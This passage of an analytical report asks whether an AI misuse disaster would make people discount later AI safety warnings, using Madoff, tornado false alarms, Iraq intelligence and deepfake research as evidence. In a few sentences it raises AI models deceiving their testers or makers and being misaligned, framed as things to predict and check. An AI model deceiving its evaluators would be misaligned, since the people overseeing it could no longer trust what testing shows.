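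Firms that offered financial planning avoided about three-quarters of the loss. Planning involves personal advice on matters such as retirement, and the economists argue that this contact builds trust. They could not assign clients to firms at random, so the difference may instead exist because people who want a financial planner are less inclined to move their money. The benefit was clear among the wealth managers, but the estimate for advisers to private funds was too uncertain to show whether planning helped.

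The damage also faded with distance from the victims. Bank deposits grew by over 5% more than expected in postal areas where a victim lived and by almost 3% more where the nearest victim was within ten miles. Beyond ten miles, deposits grew as expected. Withdrawals from advisers were concentrated in states that had both more victims and larger Jewish populations, since Madoff, who was Jewish, had found many of his victims through Jewish organisations and charities. The economists conclude that distrust spread mainly through people who knew one another and less through the media.

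This limit might not apply after an AI disaster. Madoff had about ten thousand listed victims, so most Americans probably did not know one. If a fraud robbed millions of bank customers, almost everyone would have a friend or relative who was a victim.

People can also distrust an institution without distrusting what it manages. *The diverging effect of austerity policies on trust* (2026) notes that trust in the European Central Bank fell sharply during the euro crisis, while public support for the euro stayed fairly stable. People might similarly lose trust in AI companies but continue to use AI and see little reason to restrict it.

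Neither the Madoff study nor the work on the euro measured trust in people who warn about danger. Markopolos had been right about Madoff, and the study gives no evidence that the fraud made investors less willing to listen to him. The advisers who lost clients were selling the same kind of service as Madoff. If an AI disaster also made people distrust those who resemble the culprit, a safety researcher employed by an AI company would be more likely to lose their trust than a university critic who had warned about the disaster. Losing trust in the company's researcher would still be serious, because that researcher is often the first person able to see that a new model is misaligned.

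## False alarms and response to tornado warnings

Madoff's fraud hurt honest advisers, but forecasters can lose credibility without any fraud, by warning of dangers that don't occur. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this cry-wolf effect in the 1980s by threatening people with painful shocks and then cancelling the shocks. Each false alarm made people trust the warnings less, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

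Tornado warnings are the best test outside the laboratory of whether people who live with more false alarms respond less. The National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, keeps a record of the warnings. About three-quarters are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place, so researchers can compare responses across areas.

### The price of fewer false alarms

The Weather Service judges its warnings partly by two measures:

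false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ all warnings

probability of detection = tornadoes with a warning ÷ all tornadoes

A tornado warning counts as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires, even if one forms just outside. Suppose an office issues 20 warnings in a year and tornadoes follow five of them, while two more tornadoes strike without warning. The false alarm ratio is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, and the probability of detection is 5 ÷ 7, or about 71%. Both are close to the national figures.

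A forecaster has to decide how likely a tornado must be before she issues a warning. If she raises that threshold, she will issue fewer false alarms but fail to warn of some real tornadoes. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, used frost forecasts for 60 winter nights, 18 of which were freezing. The table shows what happened when a computer program used different thresholds for advising people to salt the roads.

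| Chance of frost needed for a warning | Warnings | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 40% removed 30 false alarms, but the program then missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. The false alarm ratio fell by only 15 percentage points because the program also issued fewer correct warnings. Better forecasting can reduce both false alarms and missed freezes, but a higher threshold reduces false alarms at the expense of missing more freezes.

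The National Weather Service seems to have accepted more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) note in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that its false alarm ratio and its probability of detection have both fallen since 2012. A specialist quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said that forecasters' skill had not changed, but that they were using "a higher threshold for warning". The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (2025) found that the service had met its false alarm target in nine of the last twelve years but had consistently missed its targets for detection and advance notice. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens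 of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that these targets take no account of a tornado's strength.

Whether the exchange was worth making depends on how much harm false alarms do, and researchers disagree about that.

### Four studies, different answers

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. They estimated that false alarms and short warning times affected casualties about equally. The National Weather Service therefore could not expect to save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

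Deaths are an indirect measure of whether people heeded a warning. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the dead were in manufactured-home parks that had no storm shelters. The study may understate complacency because the researchers could not interview people who ignored the warnings and died, but it shows that failing to take shelter is poor evidence that someone disbelieved the warning.

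For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) studied 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. They telephoned local households within about a month of each and asked what they had done. Where the county's official false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

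But residents did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. Nearly 65% rated false alarms as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although more than half the warnings were false in most of these areas. After Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, the official false alarm ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and these perceptions did not predict how people responded to warnings. People may learn from false alarms without counting them. The counties may also have differed in some other way, since all 804 respondents came from 17 places, including Denver and the Bronx. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

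*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people's views of warning accuracy depended partly on the local record of false alarms and missed events. Those who thought the system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. This fits the common idea of the cry-wolf effect, but the survey measured people's intentions rather than their behavior.

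Lim and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between a county's official false alarm ratio and whether people said they had acted in a past tornado. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. The results come from four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents thought about 39% of local tornado warnings were false, when the average in their counties was about 87%. Roughly 30% lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false.

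| Study | How it measured false alarms | How it measured response | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official record | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official record | Actions reported within about a month | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Residents' impressions | Actions reported within about a month | No significant difference |
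| Ripberger and colleagues | Residents' impressions | Intended response to an imaginary warning | Less trust and weaker intentions |
| Lim and colleagues | Official record | Actions recalled from a past tornado | No significant difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Residents' impressions | Actions recalled from a past tornado | Slightly more action |

Some of the disagreement disappears when people's impressions of the false alarm rate are separated from the recorded rate. The two have little relation, so a study of one is weak evidence about the other. Impressions may also reflect attention. Someone who follows every warning will notice more false alarms and may also be quicker to shelter. That would explain another odd result in the surveys by Lim and colleagues, that people who thought warnings were more accurate were also more likely to have acted.

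This doesn't explain why Trainor and colleagues found an effect of the official ratio when Lim and colleagues did not. The margins of error in the two studies barely overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Trainor and colleagues covered few places but asked about a recent event, which people remember better than the older events Lim and colleagues asked about in twelve states.

The studies make a moderate cry-wolf effect plausible, but they don't support the idea that people stop responding to warnings altogether. More than half of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, and respondents reported much more relief and gratitude than anger when a tornado failed to appear. People probably overstate their willingness to respond, but LeClerc cites research showing that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane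 will leave again in a later emergency.

### Giving people the probability

If higher thresholds lead to more deaths from missed tornadoes, forecasters need another way to keep people heeding warnings. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) used the frost forecasts to test whether giving people the probability would help. The 354 students in the analysis played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting made sense when the chance of frost was at least 20% (1,000 ÷ 5,000). Most participants received advice based on one of the four thresholds in the first table, and some of them also saw the chance of frost as a percentage.

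Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced the false alarm ratio from 64% to 60%, but it did not significantly change how well people decided or how often they followed the advice. Showing people the percentage led them to make significantly better decisions and follow the advice more often. With the 20% threshold, it reduced the expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 a night to $991, a little under half of the way to the best possible result of $920.

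Larger changes in the threshold did affect people, and those who received the most false alarms made the worst decisions. People with the 40% threshold said they trusted the forecasts about as much as any other group did, but they followed the advice no more often than if they had never seen it. A survey of trust would have missed this effect. The stakes were small, though, and students deciding whether to salt imaginary roads may be more willing to consider percentages than a family hearing a siren.

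*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes another experiment in which probabilities were better than flat recommendations at getting people to take precautions. The recommendations sounded more certain than they were, which made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Giving people both had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster had turned risks into advice was a poor substitute for giving the probabilities.

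False alarms can still do harm when forecasters give probabilities, though. In an experiment with farmers, reported in *Weathering Climate Change*, false alarms from probabilistic forecasts made people do worse in later rounds and offer less money for a real forecast service. Vague wording may help even less. When a tornado struck Knox County, Tennessee, in August 2023, forecasters had issued a tornado watch, meaning that tornadoes could form, and a thunderstorm warning with the tag "tornado possible", but no tornado warning. A survey of 287 residents in *Tornadoes Without Warning* suggests that the tag had little influence on how they saw the risk of a tornado.

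Showing people a low probability can also discourage precautions. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was about 17% or more. But when the chance was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the percentage salted less than people who saw only a temperature, apparently because the low number made the danger easier to dismiss. LeClerc suggested telling people how much more likely the event is than usual. Medical researchers have found that such comparisons encourage precautions but can also make people too cautious.

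### Repeated alarms and missed ones

Tornado warnings are familiar in much of the United States. A failure of the dam above Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, is closer to the kind of danger that AI researchers describe, because it would be catastrophic and residents have never experienced one. In July 2020 a crew accidentally set off the dam's alarm, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident who had expected to die in 2020 said she would now wait and check. But the director of the local senior centre said the experience had left the centre better prepared.

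People were similarly divided after Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly announced an incoming missile in 2018 and took 38 minutes to correct the error. At least one survey respondent said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready next time. During the alert, a few people walked to the beach to drink wine. They presumably believed the warning but saw nothing useful to do about it.

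Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises agencies to explain their errors. A single false alarm usually doesn't weaken later responses if people understand why it happened, but repeated ones can. Explaining near misses, events that could have done harm but didn't, can also teach people about a danger. The Weather Service has no official procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why, so people are left to supply their own explanations. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, but 35% described one that nobody had good grounds to issue. One person said of the forecasters, "they lied to us and they don't know what they're talking about".

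Warnings about one danger can also affect the response to another. American authorities sent more than 96,000 emergency alerts to mobile phones between 2012 and 2025, according to the French periodical Risques Infos. The disaster researcher Jeannette Sutton told Nautilus that someone who turns off alerts after getting too many about missing people could miss one about a deadly tornado. This spillover may come more from irritation than from distrust.

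Missed events, unlike false alarms, seem to make people take more precautions. In a 2023 experiment led by Katharina Hembach-Stunden, also described by Nautilus, participants decided over ten seasons how much to spend on protection against extreme weather. They spent less when forecasts had many false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, they spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer trusted forecasts of a safe season.

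### Comparing tornadoes with AI

The missed-alarm result matters most for the claim about AI. If companies and officials had assured people that AI systems were safe and a vast fraud followed, that would be a missed alarm. On this evidence, people would believe the next reassurance less and take more precautions, the opposite of what step 5 predicts. In Ripberger and colleagues' survey, however, people who thought the Weather Service missed tornadoes also trusted it less, and lower trust went with weaker intentions to obey it. The results may differ because participants in the experiment could buy protection for themselves, while people in the survey had to act on the agency's word. Protection from a misaligned AI system would rely heavily on the word of experts, so the survey may be the better guide.

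Tornado warnings usually prove right or wrong within an hour. A 2026 warning that AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years may not prove right or wrong until 2036, so nobody can yet calculate a false alarm ratio for such warnings. Critics who accuse AI companies of crying wolf are therefore often judging warnings before the period they cover has ended.

People form impressions of how often warnings are false even without a complete record. Tornado warnings have an exact record, yet residents' estimates of the false alarm rate were still far off. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer. They could not establish whether trust shaped that impression or the reverse. If it did, a misuse disaster could create a cry-wolf effect without any new false alarms, because people who had lost trust in AI experts might remember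 more of the past warnings as false.

Acting on an AI warning can also require a much greater sacrifice than sheltering from a tornado. Under the rule in the salting experiment, a precaution is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is right exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes and may save a life, so it makes sense even if three warnings in four are false. Halting the development of an AI system could cost a company billions of dollars. A catastrophe could cause a far larger loss, which might justify halting even at a low probability, but most of that loss would fall on people outside the company. A company could therefore refuse to act on a warning that the public would be right to heed.

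Stating numerical odds would probably help AI researchers, as it helped in the salting experiment, but some people may take a 5% chance of catastrophe as a reason to relax. Researchers could also make predictions that can be checked within months, such as how often the next model will try to deceive its testers. Listeners could then judge the researchers on their record, including any false alarms.

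## Iraq's missing weapons and later intelligence warnings

False warnings about Iraq's weapons helped start a war. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could have some chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. The next month, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had both kinds of weapon and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, made the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and the invasion began in March. Search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons after the invasion.

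An American commission reported in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, but it found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change them. Britain's Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. The Federation of American Scientists describes a book by the chief weapons specialist on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, who had tried to moderate the more extreme claims and mostly failed. People therefore had reason to doubt both the agencies' competence and the honesty of the politicians who quoted them.

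The same two governments later made largely correct claims about Syria and Ukraine, so this case tests step 5, the discounting of a sound warning, more directly than the others. It is a weaker test of step 3 because the agencies had been wrong about Iraq, whereas many AI researchers would have had no part in a misuse disaster.

### The Syria vote of 2013

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The British prime minister, David Cameron, wanted to join American air strikes in response, and recalled Parliament to vote on 29 August. His motion, recorded in Hansard (2013), blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, thought it "highly likely" that Assad's forces were responsible and saw no plausible alternative. UN inspectors later confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin, and most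 outside investigators have also blamed Assad's forces.

Cameron lost by 285 votes to 272, although his motion promised a second vote before any military action. Speakers mentioned Iraq 100 times, according to the Remote Warfare Programme's *Pacifism or Pragmatism* (2018). Cameron said that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. Kaarbo and Kenealy's *Precedents, parliaments, and foreign policy* (2016) found that most members who cited Iraq were talking at least partly about how Britain had made the decision in 2003, including its use of intelligence and legal advice. Members of all parties cited Iraq as a reason for caution, so the argument was not simply partisan. But some of them would have opposed the strikes anyway and may have cited Iraq because it was persuasive.

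Some of this distrust had spread to people who were not responsible for the original error, as step 3 describes. Tony Blair, who took Britain into Iraq, was the Labour leader, while Cameron was a Conservative. Yet the Labour MP Roger Godsiff said he would never again believe an assurance from any prime minister, and the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan refused to "be duped again".

Doubting the evidence was only one reason to vote against Cameron. *Interpreting the Syria vote* (Strong, 2015) separates doubts about whether force was necessary from doubts about whether the government had the authority to use it and whether it would work. MPs who doubted the need for force asked why Assad would have ordered such an attack, and some suspected the rebels despite official assurances that the rebels lacked the means. Others thought the strikes would be too small to matter or would drag Britain into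 a civil war, which were reasons to vote no even if the intelligence was right.

Public opinion was similarly hard to interpret. Only 22% in one poll supported British intervention, but the figure doesn't show how many of the rest doubted that Assad was guilty. Labour's rival motion called for stronger evidence before any action but did not rule out force, so most members voted for at least one motion that kept military action possible.

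Party politics also mattered. Only about a tenth of members spoke, and most voted with their party. Kaarbo and Kenealy count 30 Conservative rebels and 10 from the Liberal Democrats, Cameron's coalition partners, and blame poor party management for some of the lost votes. The margin was 13 votes, so seven members changing sides would have reversed the result. Distrust left over from Iraq could easily have swayed seven members, though nobody can show that it did.

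### How long Iraq mattered in Parliament

A year later, Parliament approved air strikes in Iraq against the Islamic State group (ISIS), and 57% of poll respondents supported them. Strong points out that ministers no longer needed secret intelligence to prove the threat, because anyone could watch videos of ISIS fighters killing hostages. The Iraqi government had also asked for help, which removed much of the doubt about the authority for the strikes, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it fits the earlier argument that people who distrust a source may still respond to evidence they can see for themselves.

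In April 2018 Theresa May, then prime minister, ordered an operation in Syria almost identical to the one Cameron had proposed. She didn't ask Parliament first, and she won the vote that followed. Strong's *UK intervention in Syria* found that 56 members from her party and its Northern Irish allies supported her after opposing Cameron or abstaining in 2013, while 13 of Cameron's supporters did not support her. The share of speeches that mentioned Iraq had nearly halved since 2013. Members who mentioned Iraq were more likely than average to vote against the government in 2013, but less likely in 2018.

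Strong thinks May won mainly because she acted before the vote, so members could already see that the strikes had not started a wider war. But he thinks she would probably have won a vote held before the strikes too, because many members had come to see the 2013 refusal as a mistake. On this evidence, the distrust was still strong ten years after the invasion of Iraq but had weakened considerably after fifteen.

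### Who doubted the warnings about Ukraine

In October 2021 President Biden's advisers told him that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine on several fronts. At a summit in Rome at the end of the month, he shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) reports that all except the British prime minister found an invasion implausible. In mid-November the US director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed NATO's ambassadors. Those from Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted her assessment, while French and German officials questioned it.

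Iraq was part of the reason some European governments doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) quotes a newspaper reconstruction in which Paris and Berlin remembered the emphatic American claims of 2003, and Iraq overshadowed all the discussions before the invasion. Some officials also remembered that, only months earlier, Washington had overestimated how long Afghanistan's government would survive the American withdrawal. Oana Lungescu, formerly NATO's longest-serving spokesperson, also attributes some of the scepticism to Iraq in RUSI's *Intelligence sharing by the US and its allies has saved lives* (2025).

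But the doubters' own accounts emphasise other reasons. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, said that French intelligence expected the conquest of Ukraine to have "a monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, report that French military intelligence understood the Russian build-up well. It was right about the cost, but wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin would weigh it as a Western government would. Bruno Kahl, then head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. He was in Kyiv when the invasion began, and special forces reportedly had to rescue him.

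Much of the disagreement was therefore about Putin's intentions. A government could think the Americans were honest, accept their count of Russian tanks and still expect a bluff. Some officials in Washington also expected a bluff.

A country's position on the Iraq war also didn't reliably predict its response to the warning about Ukraine. Canada had refused to join the invasion of Iraq but believed the warning. Italy's government had supported the war, but its leader in 2021 was sceptical of the warning. Britain had shared in the intelligence failure over Iraq. Stars and Stripes' *Intelligence community made right call on Russia invasion* (2022) reports that Britain believed the new warning partly because its own agencies had reached the same conclusion. The Iraq failure probably made doubt easier to justify, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the main cause.

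Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also doubted that a full invasion was coming. He wanted more specific information and asked why the Americans had not sent better weapons if the danger was so urgent. He also feared economic panic. Gustafson and colleagues cite an estimate that the invasion scare cost Ukraine more than $15 billion. Zelensky's military intelligence chief largely agreed with the Americans about the timing, but Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region, where fighting had continued since 2014.

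### What the doubt cost

Ukraine suffered the clearest harm. Its military commander, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance. According to PBS's *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion*, Washington wanted Ukraine to move forces from the west of the country to defend Kyiv. When Russia attacked from the north, its troops there outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1. They also surprised the defenders at Hostomel airport, outside the capital, even though CIA director William Burns had told Zelensky six weeks earlier that Russia intended to seize it.

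Very little of the harm from Ukraine's late preparation can be blamed on the Iraq intelligence failure, because Zelensky had other reasons to doubt the warnings. He had reason to worry that a mass mobilisation could damage the economy and give Putin an excuse to attack. Ukraine held Kyiv anyway, and although earlier preparation might have saved lives and territory, nobody can say how much.

The harm that doubt caused among the allies is harder to identify because they began preparing before they agreed on the intelligence. After about a month of briefings, the doubtful governments consented to start planning in case the Americans were right. Jones describes this as a deliberate choice to let both sides keep their own view of the intelligence. According to NDU Press (2023), the American effort probably allowed a faster response to the invasion, although the effect of the whole campaign remains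 debatable.

This seriously complicates the AI claim. Step 6 is that discounting a warning leads to worse decisions, but these governments discounted the warning and still took some useful precautions. They could do so because planning was cheap. Halting a profitable AI project would be expensive, but a country that was still unconvinced could prepare the legal powers and inspection teams for a halt.

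### Predictions that outsiders could check

American officials knew that Iraq had damaged their credibility, and they published far more intelligence than usual. They also wanted to expose Russian excuses for war before Russia could use them. A team from several agencies chose information to release, and intelligence experts decided what they could make public without revealing how they had obtained it. On 3 December 2021 officials gave The Washington Post a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs of the Russian build-up. They later made claims about Russian sabotage teams, blood supplies and a plan to film a fake atrocity.

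Commercial satellite companies let journalists and the public check troop movements for themselves. On 17 February, Secretary of State Antony Blinken described the expected attack to the Security Council, where Powell had spoken in 2003. He predicted that Russian forces would advance on Kyiv (Rev, 2022). He acknowledged that earlier intelligence had proved wrong but, as The Hill reports, said he had come "not to start a war but to prevent one".

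A simple calculation helps explain why specific predictions can rebuild trust. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a source is reliable. She expects a reliable source to get a specific prediction right 80% of the time and an unreliable one 30% of the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats each prediction as a separate test:

odds that the source is reliable = odds before × (0.80 ÷ 0.30) for each correct prediction × (0.20 ÷ 0.70) for each wrong one

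Three correct predictions raise her belief that the source is reliable from 30% to about 89%. Two correct predictions and one wrong one raise it only to about 47%. A vague prediction, such as that tensions may rise, hardly changes her view, because an unreliable source would get that right almost as often as a reliable one.

The actual record was mixed. The table includes statements made in private and draws on Jones and Gustafson and colleagues.

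| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Russia was planning a large offensive in early 2022 | Correct: the invasion began on 24 February |
| Russian forces would try to seize Hostomel airport | Correct |
| The invasion was likely on 20 January | Wrong by five weeks |
| The invasion could come on 16 February | Wrong by eight days |
| Russia would use a fake video as an excuse for war | Hard to judge, because exposure may have changed the plan |
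| Kyiv could easily fall | Wrong: Ukraine held the city |

The wrong dates gave sceptics an argument against the warnings. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* notes that critics accused Western officials of crying wolf and brought up Iraq, while Moscow called the warnings hysteria. Kahl later said that the British and Americans had got the timing wrong before they got it right.

There is little evidence that publishing the intelligence persuaded the doubtful governments before the war. Biden was still trying to convince some allies on 18 February. French military intelligence changed its mind only on the evening before the invasion, when it was too late to prepare much. It did so after receiving intelligence from NATO allies, so private sharing may have mattered more than publication.

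Trust seems to have recovered mainly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine proved the warning right. Burns said allied leaders had stressed how much the credibility of American intelligence helped to unite them, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that the agencies had at least partly restored their reputations at home after Iraq. Neither source measures trust before and after the invasion. The historians also warn that officials could lose this trust again. One official later said that published intelligence need not be "solid" if releasing it early would disrupt Putin's plans.

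A public warning can also look mistaken if it works. Blinken hoped that describing the invasion would help prevent it. If Putin had called it off, many people would have concluded that the Americans had been wrong again. Similarly, if an AI company delayed a dangerous model because of a researcher's warning, the researcher could be left with no disaster to point to as evidence.

Short-term predictions about how a new model will behave in tests would partly avoid this, because they can prove right without a disaster. An independent laboratory could run the tests, much as satellite companies let outsiders check the Russian build-up. Outside checks would be harder when a company withholds the evidence for its warning. Even a public test might settle only part of the argument, since France saw Russia's army clearly and still misjudged what Putin would do with it. Similarly, people could agree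 that an AI system can deceive its makers but disagree about whether it would do so outside the laboratory.

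## AI fakes and AI-enabled fraud so far

Criminals and propagandists already use AI, though on a smaller scale than the disaster in the claim. Researchers have also tested how fake recordings, and talk of them, affect what people believe. The experiments described here bear on whether AI misuse lowers trust at all, which is an earlier step in the claimed sequence. None of them tested a warning about misaligned AI. AI misuse has mostly made people doubt particular recordings and has had much less effect on their trust in institutions.

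### Doubt without deception

A deepfake is a realistic computer-generated recording of a real person. In 2018 the comedian Jordan Peele and the website BuzzFeed made one in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump, and then a split screen shows Peele supplying the voice. Political scientists later used it in an experiment with 2,005 British adults. Some saw only a clip of 4 or 26 seconds that ended with the insult, and others saw the whole video.

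Of those who saw the shortest clip, 15% thought Obama had called Trump that name and 35% did not know. Of those who saw the reveal, 17% thought he had and 28% did not know. Hiding the reveal made people less certain, but no more likely to believe the fake. The experiment had no group that saw no deepfake, so it can't show how much doubt the video created. Some people may also have reasonably answered that they didn't know what Obama had said in private.

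WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an American experiment by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger. Deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample that an invented scandal had happened, but headlines and audio recordings with equivalent false stories were just as convincing.

A fake can also harm a politician among people who don't find the fake credible. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, participants rated a deepfake low in credibility but still formed a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician in it. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that a fake video influenced even people who said they believed the warning that it was fake. Exposing the fakes after a disinformation disaster would therefore not fully repair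 the damage.

The damage may not last long, though. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment in two countries in which the harm to a politician's reputation mostly faded within a week. The videos didn't change wider political beliefs either. Americans who watched a fake video of Nancy Pelosi did not become more favourable to the Capitol riot.

People also seem to be growing warier of fake pictures and videos, but they may be missing false text written by AI, which is less conspicuous. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, participants were more sceptical of visual fakes but found false AI-written text more credible. *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685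 people from ten countries and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. Their effects on credibility and on people's willingness to share them depended on media literacy.

### Doubting what is real

Wariness is useful only if people direct it at fakes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested whether warnings help people do this. They hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Of 1,396 Americans, half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Above the video, some people in each group also saw a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

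The warning did not help people tell a real video from a fake one. On a seven-point scale, it raised their belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points when the video was fake and by 0.73 points when it was real.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise would have surprised many of them. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%, and lowered the share who knew that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

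Other measures against misinformation can have the same side effect. Researchers tested six interventions, consisting of fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage, on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States, five of the six reduced belief in false claims, but four also reduced belief in true ones. The pattern was similar in Poland, while the effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both effects had disappeared.

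Some warnings may not have this effect. In an article in The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues also caution that they tested only an alarming message, placed directly above the video. After a real disaster, people would hear such messages in the news for months. The effect might then last far longer than a week, or people might get used to the warnings and ignore them.

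### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence fake, once people know that fakes are common. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that politicians can win support this way. In five experiments, 15,287 Americans were told about or shown real scandals in which former politicians had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed political enemies.

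When participants had read about the scandal, both versions raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. When participants had watched the scandal on video, three of four tests found no significant effect. In the fourth, just after the American elections of November 2022, blaming enemies raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

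After the denial, people supported the politician more but didn't consistently believe the scandal less. Some may have welcomed the denial as a reason to stay loyal without being persuaded by it.

A newer German experiment, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found a dividend for video too. The 182 participants, most of them students, watched a real video of one of two American politicians slurring their words during a speech, then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video was fake.

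This does not directly contradict the American result, because the comparison was with an apology, not silence. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the accusation. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points), so much of the rest may reflect how badly people took the apology. Still, Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, more than a year after the last American experiment, and deepfakes had improved by then.

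Outside the laboratory, people have doubted real recordings for years. In 2019, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped set off an unsuccessful military coup. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which police accused a woman of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation.

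*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how a commander before the International Criminal Court might respond to a video of himself giving an unlawful order. He could say that someone had cloned his voice, which could have procedural value even if the judges did not believe him. The encyclopaedia entry *Liar's dividend* gives an example of this tactic failing. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was charged over the Capitol riot, argued that evidence against him might be AI-generated, but a jury convicted Reffitt in 2022.

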